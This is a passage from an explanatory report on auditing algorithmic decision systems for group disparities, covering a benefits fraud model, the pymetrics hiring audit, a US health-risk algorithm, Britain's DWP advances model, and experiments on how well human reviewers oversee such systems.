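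Investigators can also distort the results by checking some people's claims more closely than others. If they search foreign documents line by line for small errors they would overlook in other files, they will record more claims from people born abroad as invalid. Some wrongful flags are then counted as correct in the table, and the group's base rate appears to rise. A provider that retrains the model on these records may teach it to flag even more people born abroad. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a related problem in hiring data, where rebalancing the records seemed to produce parity but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

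The simplest fix is to check some unflagged claims at random. If the agency investigates one in ten, each invalid claim it finds represents about ten. It should pay these claimants as normal during the check, since they have done nothing to attract suspicion. The estimates will be rough. Among 94 randomly chosen claims from native-born people, the agency would expect to find two invalid ones and so estimate 20 missed cases, give or take 13. It may need several years of checks, or results from other agencies, before it can compare missed-case rates between groups. Chugg and colleagues' test allows random samples in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others, so the agency could check a larger share of claims from its smaller groups without spoiling the comparison.

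In parallel human review, caseworkers assess the same claims as the model without seeing its scores, as they did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot, and the agency compares the two sets of decisions. The comparison shows what each would miss and helps the director estimate how fair the fallback process is. But agreement between caseworkers and the model doesn't prove that either is right, because both may be biased against claims with foreign payslips. Thoroughly investigating the claims on which they disagree, and a random sample of the rest, would help show which decisions were right.

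### Late outcomes and missing group labels

Investigations take about six weeks, so the latest table always includes flagged claims with no result. This matters more when some groups wait longer than others. Suppose translation delays the files of people born abroad, and 30 of their 120 wrongly flagged claims are still open when the analyst draws up the table. If she leaves out the open cases, the group's wrongful-flag rate falls from 12% to 9.3%, and most of the gap disappears. She should group claims by the month they arrived, wait until nearly all of that month's investigations have closed, and list the open ones by group, because a large backlog for one group is itself a disparity.

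The agency records country of birth because assessing claims requires it. Many organisations have no such record for the groups they worry about. They can guess ethnicity from surnames or postcodes, but wrong guesses make a difference between groups harder to detect. If a fifth of the labels in each of our two groups were wrong, the observed rates would be 8.8% and 11.2%. The gap would shrink from 4 percentage points to 2.4, and the agency would need about 2,450 people per group to detect it instead of 880.

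The EU now lets deployers, under strict conditions, use sensitive data to look for bias, while the US federal government is dismantling rules that encouraged employers to keep data on group membership. Under the EEOC's hiring guidelines, employers should keep records that show the impact of their selection methods by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept these records and employs too few people from a group, enforcement agencies may infer that the method has an adverse impact. This rule removes much of the advantage of not collecting the data, and a benefits regulator could adopt a similar one.

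In June 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (unequal effects without proof of intent) are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion does not change the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, according to another National Law Review article.

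Separately, the commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). It had used the reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. They covered whole workforces and could not have shown whether a particular hiring system was fair, but without them an outside investigator has one less way to notice that an employer's system deserves a closer look.

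### When staff override the system more for some groups

A flag harms a claimant only if a caseworker acts on it. Suppose that caseworkers at the smaller agency quickly clear half of the wrongly flagged claims from people born in the country, but only a quarter of those from people born abroad, whose documents take longer to read. The model wrongly flagged 80 claims from the first group and 120 from the second, so 40 and 90 claims are wrongly held. Innocent people born abroad are then more than twice as likely as those born in the country to have their money held, although they were only one and a half times as likely to be flagged.

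Caseworkers' corrections can also hide a model's bias. If caseworkers notice that the model wrongly flags people born abroad more often, they may clear more of those flags, so that the final decisions look equal. A reviewer who sees only those decisions will think the model is fair, until the experienced caseworkers leave or a rise in claims means there is less time for each file.

The agency should therefore record the model's output, the caseworker's decision and the eventual outcome separately. Kumar and Varshney recommend that hospitals regularly review how often clinicians reject AI recommendations for patients of different races, sexes, ages and languages. If the rates differ, a committee should work out whether the model is making more errors for one group or the clinicians are treating its advice differently. The committee can't tell from the override rates alone, because staff should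 override a model more often where it is wrong more often. It can make a fairer comparison by taking only the flags that later proved wrong and calculating what share of them staff caught in each group.

The answer affects what the reviewer should do. In the first case above, people born abroad have 50 more wrongful holds than people born in the country. If caseworkers cleared half of the wrongful flags in both groups, the difference would be 20, so much of the gap comes from how they handle the flags. Suspending the model would leave the same caseworkers deciding which foreign documents to trust. Faster translation, or a second reader for those files, might release more people's rent money than a suspension would, and cost much less.

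## What audits of deployed systems found and what followed

Our director has both the records and the authority to act on them. The researchers who audited a health-risk algorithm in 2019 and a hiring system in 2026 had records but no authority over either system. Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), had both, and it kept its fraud model running after finding large disparities in it.

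### Hiring scores, one position at a time

The hiring system comes from pymetrics, a company whose online games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its database. An applicant who scores below 0.5 gets a "do not recommend" rating. Each position attracts about 2,400 applications on average, so a recruiter probably won't look at that applicant again.

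*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data and could not edit or veto the research. The researchers signed non-disclosure agreements covering proprietary company information, and their access expired at the end of 2025.

They tested each position separately. A position failed if it broke the four-fifths rule for a group and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested.

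| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions that failed | 82 | 47 |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (26% of the group's total) | 115,317 (15%) |
| Shortfall | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The shortfall is how many more of a group's applications would have advanced if the model had recommended that group at the top group's rate. If the top group's rate for a position is 60% and the rate for Asian applicants is 35%, the shortfall is 250 for 1,000 Asian applications. Across the positions that failed, the gap between the two rates averaged about 25 percentage points for Asian applicants and 29 for Black applicants.

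These totals are rough. The calculation covers only positions that had already failed and compares each group with whichever group did best there, so chance probably inflates the gaps a little. But about 60% of applicants gave no race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount the harm.

### How pooling hides a disparity

The pooled selection rates in the table pass the four-fifths rule, since 52.5% is 90% of 58.3%. Pymetrics' own researchers had published a pooled analysis in 2023 and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

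Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, illustrates the problem with warehouse and finance jobs. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 720 of 900 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Finance | 90 of 300 (30%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Both pooled | 810 of 1,200 (67.5%) | 690 of 1,200 (57.5%) |

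The finance model recommends Black applicants at 60% of the white rate, a shortfall of 60 applications. The warehouse model treats both groups alike. Yet the pooled figures make Black applicants look favoured, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, for which the model recommends nearly everyone.

Pooling positions by occupation can also hide failures in individual positions. For management jobs in the pymetrics data, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, which passes, but five of the 34 positions failed.

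New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's worked example appears to merge data from several employers. If an auditor does the same, an employer can't tell from a pass whether the tool would pass for its own finance jobs. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covered pymetrics. According to the *Summary of Bias Audit Results* from Harver, which now owns pymetrics, the audit concluded that the assessments met the required standards for fairness. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the Stanford-led study, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

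Pymetrics also tries to remove bias from each model before release. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained all of them during training to avoid adverse impact. A model that meets this constraint in training can still have an adverse impact in use, for instance if applicants differ from the people in the training data.

Testing each position separately leaves out small positions. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test outcomes for Black applicants. An auditor can recover some of the lost information by calculating the gap within each position and then averaging the gaps, so that warehouse applicants are never compared with finance applicants. Our director could do the same with types of claim. If people born abroad mostly file simple claims that the model rarely flags, her single table may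 understate any gap in how it treats complicated ones.

### Rejections that no single employer can see

Among people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics, 10% got a "do not recommend" every time, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models screened people for more than one employer, so a second application was sometimes judged by the same model on the same results.

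For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The contrast suggests that sharing a vendor affects this share, but the two datasets differ in many other ways that could also contribute, including the kinds of job.

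The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 real applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers assumed that people apply only to jobs connected to their earlier choices, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

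An employer that reviewed its own outcome data would see none of this, because it knows whom it turned away but not where else they applied. Only the vendor, or a regulator with the vendor's records, could link an applicant's rejections across employers.

Harver did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment, so its audit summary is the closest thing to a public defence. The study does not report that Harver or any employer changed or suspended a model because of the findings. The researchers published results by occupation rather than by employer, so each client would have to repeat the analysis on its own positions to learn whether it has a problem. US employers have less reason to check now that federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact enforcement. Bana advises those that do check to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they perform.

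### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The health-risk case is older, and it turned out differently because the developer cooperated. Hospitals and insurers in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

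The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care and used that prediction as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one could see a specialist and received $8,000 of care, while the other couldn't and received $6,000. An accurate forecast of cost would rank the second patient as healthier.

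Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity because they had a direct measure of health as well as cost. An audit that compared the scores only with actual costs would have found little wrong, since the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

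The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. In tests, the new target cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Changing the target made more sense than suspension here, because switching the score off would have taken a route to extra help away from sick people of both groups, and the fault was specific enough to repair. But a successful test of a new version doesn't replace the old one in every hospital that runs it. In the meantime, a hospital could have ranked patients by their number of chronic illnesses, which it can count from its own records. Soon after the study appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, asking it to show that the algorithm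 did not discriminate or else stop using it. The study reports no hospital that suspended the algorithm.

### The British model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. A Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) model scores these requests for fraud risk before payment and refers the high-risk ones to a member of staff, who approves or refuses them.

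The disparities became public after a legal charity, the Public Law Project, used freedom of information rules to obtain an internal DWP analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. According to the Public Law Project, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee drew on the charity's evidence when it criticised the department's understanding of its own machine learning, and DWP then committed to publishing its analysis of bias.

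*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's resulting fairness assessment, covers April 2024 to March 2025. DWP compared how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused the advance, an outcome it counted as a correct referral. In these comparisons, a value of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
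|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The department could not analyse ethnic origin, disability or sex because too few claimants had answered its equality questions.

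DWP considers a result "good" when both ratios move in the same direction. It therefore found no problem with couples, although referred couples were only about a quarter as likely as referred single claimants to have made a request that staff refused.

A claimant would care more about the chance of being referred for nothing. DWP did not publish that, but its ratios put limits on it. Let *r* be the ratio for referral, *c* the ratio for correct referral, and *P* the share of the comparison group's referrals that were correct. The relative likelihood of being referred and then approved is

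$$r\times\frac{1-cP}{1-P}$$

When *c* is below 1, this ratio is at least *r*, so people aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be referred and then cleared, and non-UK nationals were at least 2.3 times as likely as UK nationals. For couples, the ratio rises above 1 if more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct. In that case, couples were more likely than single people to be referred and then cleared, yet DWP classed the result as good.

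### Why the department kept the model

DWP found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and concluded that continuing was "reasonable and proportionate". It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and then measure the effect.

Its main reason was that a person makes every decision. Staff don't see the score or know that the model sent the request, and some low-risk requests are mixed in. Staff can't defer to a flag they don't know about, so this is a better safeguard than many agencies have, but it doesn't affect who gets referred.

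DWP also argued that a referral does little harm to an honest claimant. The median delay for requests that the model referred and staff approved was one day. But the median doesn't show the longest waits, and it excludes people whom staff wrongly refused. One day is still far less than the six weeks in our housing example, and a director facing a one-day delay could reasonably tolerate a larger gap.

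The argument about effectiveness is weaker. DWP says the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample, which it built from high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed two. DWP must have reweighted the sample or meant something else by the phrase, but it doesn't explain which in its published method.

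The model's savings were also small. After a hearing in December 2025, the department's top civil servant wrote to the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Per year, that is at most about 0.2% of the £800 million that DWP pays in advances. According to the fairness assessment, the model had contributed to a fall of more than half in advances fraud, but Schofield attributed a considerably larger effect to the department's controls as a whole. DWP would have found the model harder to justify if it had weighed the model's own savings against the disparities.

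DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, assigns responsibility for the model to the head of the department's risk and intelligence service. According to the record, DWP retrains the model if performance drops significantly or "if a fairness assessment identifies statistical disparities". The record gives no numerical threshold for either condition and no trigger for suspending the model. DWP withholds the scale of use and the model's design from the public.

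One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, visited DWP and examined classified information. IMA (2026) reports being assured that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out direct use of nationality as the explanation for the gap, but the model still referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often.

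### A second model, now on trial

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, what share investigators had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply did not mention the advances model and gave no rates, although the department had published some of the figures a year earlier. The reply may be accurate if DWP does not count a staff check on an advance as an investigation.

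A month later, DWP was testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews check the accuracy of claims that may be wrong. DWP again says staff will make all the decisions. However, claimants already depend on the payments under review, so the one-day delay for advances doesn't indicate how much harm a wrongful selection could do.

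DWP has reason to check this model for disparities between groups before expanding it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal analyses of several other DWP pilot tools and says they also contain disparities, including by age (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). Stopping is also easiest during a trial, because the department still has staff who know how to select claims without the model. DWP could publish, before it sees the results, how large a gap between groups would end the trial.

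### Finding the cause and comparing the alternative

An audit of outcomes can show that a disparity exists without showing its cause. The pymetrics gaps might arise because an employer's current staff, whom the model learns to imitate, are mostly from one group. They might also arise because game results differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the job, or because the applicant pools differ in ways that matter for the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations. They also couldn't say whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well.

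The health researchers could identify a cause because they could compare two outcomes. DWP has no equivalent comparison and treats a refusal by its own staff as proof of fraud, so any bias in staff decisions would make the model look more accurate than it is.

A reviewer can suspend a system without knowing what caused the problem, but an engineer needs to know the cause to fix it. DWP promised to retrain its model before it had explained the nationality gap, and retraining on the same staff decisions could reproduce the gap.

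The audits don't show whether people would fare better without the system. Stanford HAI's claim that the hiring tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the data, because the study has no record of how the same employers chose applicants before they bought the software. In the experiment with invented applications, about 7% of positions showed discrimination against distinctively Black names, compared with the 11% of pymetrics positions that failed for Black applicants. But the invented applicants were equally qualified by design and the real ones may not have been, so the two percentages measure different things. Earlier research on whether people fare better without hiring algorithms has had mixed results.

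DWP could make the comparison for advances by sending a random sample of requests through its previous process and comparing refusals and waiting times by group, much as Amsterdam compared its welfare model with caseworkers. Under that process, DWP verified every claimant's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment, which probably delayed far more honest people but may have spread the delay more evenly. DWP already gives staff a mix of high-risk and low-risk requests without revealing the scores. Publishing the refusal rates for that mix by nationality and age, weighted to represent all requests, would provide a first estimate, at little cost, of how evenly staff decide without seeing the scores.

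## Experiments on whether human reviewers notice and act

DWP kept its model mainly because a person makes every decision. Experimenters have tested how much protection this gives by showing people faulty or biased recommendations and recording what they do. People often let errors through, and they also reject advice that is better than their own judgment.

### Recruiters and bankers who knew about the bias

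In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game about repaying borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

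About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from an AI that used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned the first group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

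That weak influence was still enough to reverse the gender gap. Professionals favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the discriminatory AI. The discriminatory AI also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Reviewers can therefore pass on a system's bias even when they ignore most of its advice.

Pay may help explain why the warning had so little effect. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by choosing for themselves, so anyone who resisted the discriminatory one was likely to lose money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right.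 EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Résumé screeners who did not know

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose more candidates from one group than the other. The results for high-status jobs were:

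| AI recommendations | Share of AI recommendations for white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

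Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Some who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still changed their choices. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

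*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), a University of Washington press release, describes an experiment showing that adding a person won't remove a bias that the person has no means of seeing. Our caseworker is in the same position. The release also concludes that even if people can recognise AI bias, their awareness isn't strong enough to cancel it, but the experiment can't really show this. The researchers hid its purpose from participants, who saw only three sets of recommendations each, and nobody can reliably detect a racial pattern in so few. With four equally good candidates, following the AI was also a reasonable way to break a tie, which may be why people followed it so much more closely than the Italian and German professionals did.

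### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to doubt it, leads people to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

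When a system is nearly always right, a busy person is often sensible to rely on it. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit can become what Sterz and colleagues, using a term from earlier research, call "learned carelessness". Checking more doesn't necessarily help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. Some of its results were correct, some failed visibly and some had silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose the fault, or saw evidence of it and misread it. A disparity between groups is also a silent defect, because every individual decision can look normal.

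The EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that many causes of this bias, such as motivation and working conditions, are outside the provider's control. For example, an on-screen warning from the provider won't help much if the deployer gives reviewers only two minutes per file.

People also make the opposite error, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which introduced the term, found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the model's.

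*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie detection experiment in which people lost much accuracy by rejecting good advice. Those who saw predictions from a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time themselves. Those who saw predictions from a weak model were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the model alone. Neither group achieved what Gaube and colleagues call "synergy", the most demanding standard of oversight, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

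Gaudeul and colleagues think the professionals in their study showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because they rejected so much profitable advice. But the discriminatory AI still changed whom they favoured. People can therefore miss the benefit of a system's accuracy and still be influenced by its bias.

In 2019, Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) summarises this and similar research. It reports that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people usually depart from the advice on the wrong occasions and show racial bias in how they use it. It finds the same pattern among working judges, who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on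 white defendants with the same score.

### Separating ability from willingness

A reviewer who accepts a faulty output may have been unable to recognise the fault, or may have had doubts and accepted it anyway. Langer and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise.

Signal detection theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound outputs and one, higher on the scale, for faulty outputs. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and measures the reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. She intervenes whenever an impression passes her personal cut-off. Response bias, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to that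 cut-off, and measures her willingness to intervene. A positive *c* means she is reluctant.

If *H* is the share of faulty outputs she catches, *F* is the share of sound outputs she wrongly rejects, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)}{2}$$

Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. Her sensitivity is 0.52 + 0.84, or about 1.37. Her response bias is about 0.16, which means she is slightly reluctant to intervene.

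A reviewer who corrects 70% of a system's wrong decisions but reverses 20% of its right ones can do more harm than good when the system is accurate. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, she corrects 70 of those but reverses 180 of the 900 that were right, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 210. Accuracy falls from 90% to 79%, close to what happened in the lie-detection experiment. She is still worth having if a missed fault does much more damage than a wrong rejection. If it does five times as much, and the system's errors are all missed faults while the ones she adds are all wrong rejections, the total harm falls from 500 units to 330.

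Training, incentives and workload could change her results in different ways. The values of *d′* and *c* below are invented, and the percentages follow from them:

| Situation | *d′* | *c* | Faulty outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.37 | 0.16 | 70% | 20% |
| She trains on files with known errors | 2.00 | 0.16 | 80% | 12% |
| Her manager counts overrides against her | 1.37 | 0.80 | 45% | 7% |
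| Her manager penalises missed faults | 1.37 | −0.30 | 84% | 35% |
| She has much less time for each file | 0.70 | 0.16 | 58% | 31% |

Incentives reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, so only better sensitivity improves both percentages. If managers judge a reviewer by her catch rate alone, she can raise it by rejecting more of everything. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear it will prove right, which would raise *c* without changing their sensitivity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput, and that reviewers train on cases known to be wrong.

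Green cites research showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Explanations sometimes even make people trust wrong advice more. Green is more hopeful about asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which has improved results in some experiments. Our housing agency could try this by having caseworkers assess a file before they learn whether the model flagged it.

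Interpreting these numbers requires a definition of a faulty output. This is easy enough for a lie detector, which is either right or wrong. It is harder for fairness, and Langer and colleagues point out that reviewers need a chosen standard before anyone can measure how well they detect unfairness. In the résumé experiment, the candidates were equally qualified, so each recommendation was defensible on its own and the unfairness appeared only in the pattern across many recommendations.

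### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects, which she can't do with a stop button that doesn't work. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the risk and what to do about it. She needs self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or numbed by a dull job. She also needs intentions that fit the role, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

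The Italian and German professionals had complete power over each choice, and the researchers had told them about the bias. The problem was probably their intentions, since their pay rewarded picking the strongest performer and the interviewees put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe almost the same problem, which they call a role conflict. An HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness may find that the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

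The résumé screeners also had power over each choice, but they had no information about the bias and only four minutes to think. The people supervising the programming agent could run any check they liked, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Epistemic access therefore requires understanding the data as well as receiving it. Our director could receive the table every quarter and still fail this condition if she thinks a five-point gap is ordinary noise.

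The experiments can't prove the four conditions right or wrong, because the conditions partly define effectiveness. The conditions are most useful for finding out why a particular arrangement fails. For example, more training won't help a reviewer whose manager punishes overrides. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions make an overseer morally responsible for reducing a risk. So if the agency never showed our caseworker the disparity, it can't fairly blame her for failing to correct it.

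### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green thinks governments blame overseers unfairly in this way. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches depend on abilities people mostly lack.

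Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, then shifts blame for its errors from the leaders who bought it to the staff who use it. This objection would matter even if people were better at overseeing these systems. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green also describes an Austrian employment service that praised its algorithm's precision but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

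DWP's defence of its advances model partly fits this pattern, because the department relied on the human decision to justify keeping the model. But DWP had at least hidden the scores from its staff and published the disparities.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. That evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use the system. The public would review the explanation, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Some uses would be ruled out no matter how accurate the algorithm was. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

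One answer to Green is that oversight sometimes works. Green himself cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The Parliament Magazine article mentions similar successes and argues that the law should require organisations to test their oversight. This is compatible with Green's proposal, which also requires evidence, but the article is more optimistic that human oversight would pass. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues suggests measures for such a test, including how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs and how well the arrangement performs over the long term.

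In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) accepts that people are bad overseers but concludes, more radically, that they should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice least when they most need it. Such a commitment would have helped the people with the accurate lie detector, but it would be a bad rule for our caseworker, who can find a payslip that was missing from the model's data. It also makes somebody like our director more necessary, because if nobody corrects individual outputs, all of the system's errors reach the public.

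An agency can test a model and its overseers before approving it, but outcome data arrive only after launch, and a model that passed every test could still show a five-point gap a year later. Green's evidence concerns a different task from the director's. He defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, and separates it from institutional ways of governing algorithms. Suspension authority is institutional, so his findings about caseworkers and judges don't show that a director with a good table of outcomes would do badly.

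### From single outputs to whole systems

None of the experiments on hiring, lie detection or programming put anyone in the director's position, with a table of aggregate results and the power to switch the system off. The Italian and German professionals came closest because they were warned about the whole system, but they could act on the warning only one applicant at a time.

The director has an advantage over the reviewer in sensitivity. At the smaller agency in our earlier example, the test statistic for a fair model would centre on zero, while a real four-point gap would move its centre to 1.33 after two months and 2.98 after ten, which are the table's *d′* values. Using the table, the director can detect a faulty model about as well after two months as our reviewer can detect a faulty output, and more than twice as well after ten. As claims accumulate over time, the table's sensitivity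 improves more than training could improve a caseworker's. The main uncertainty is then whether the director is willing to act.

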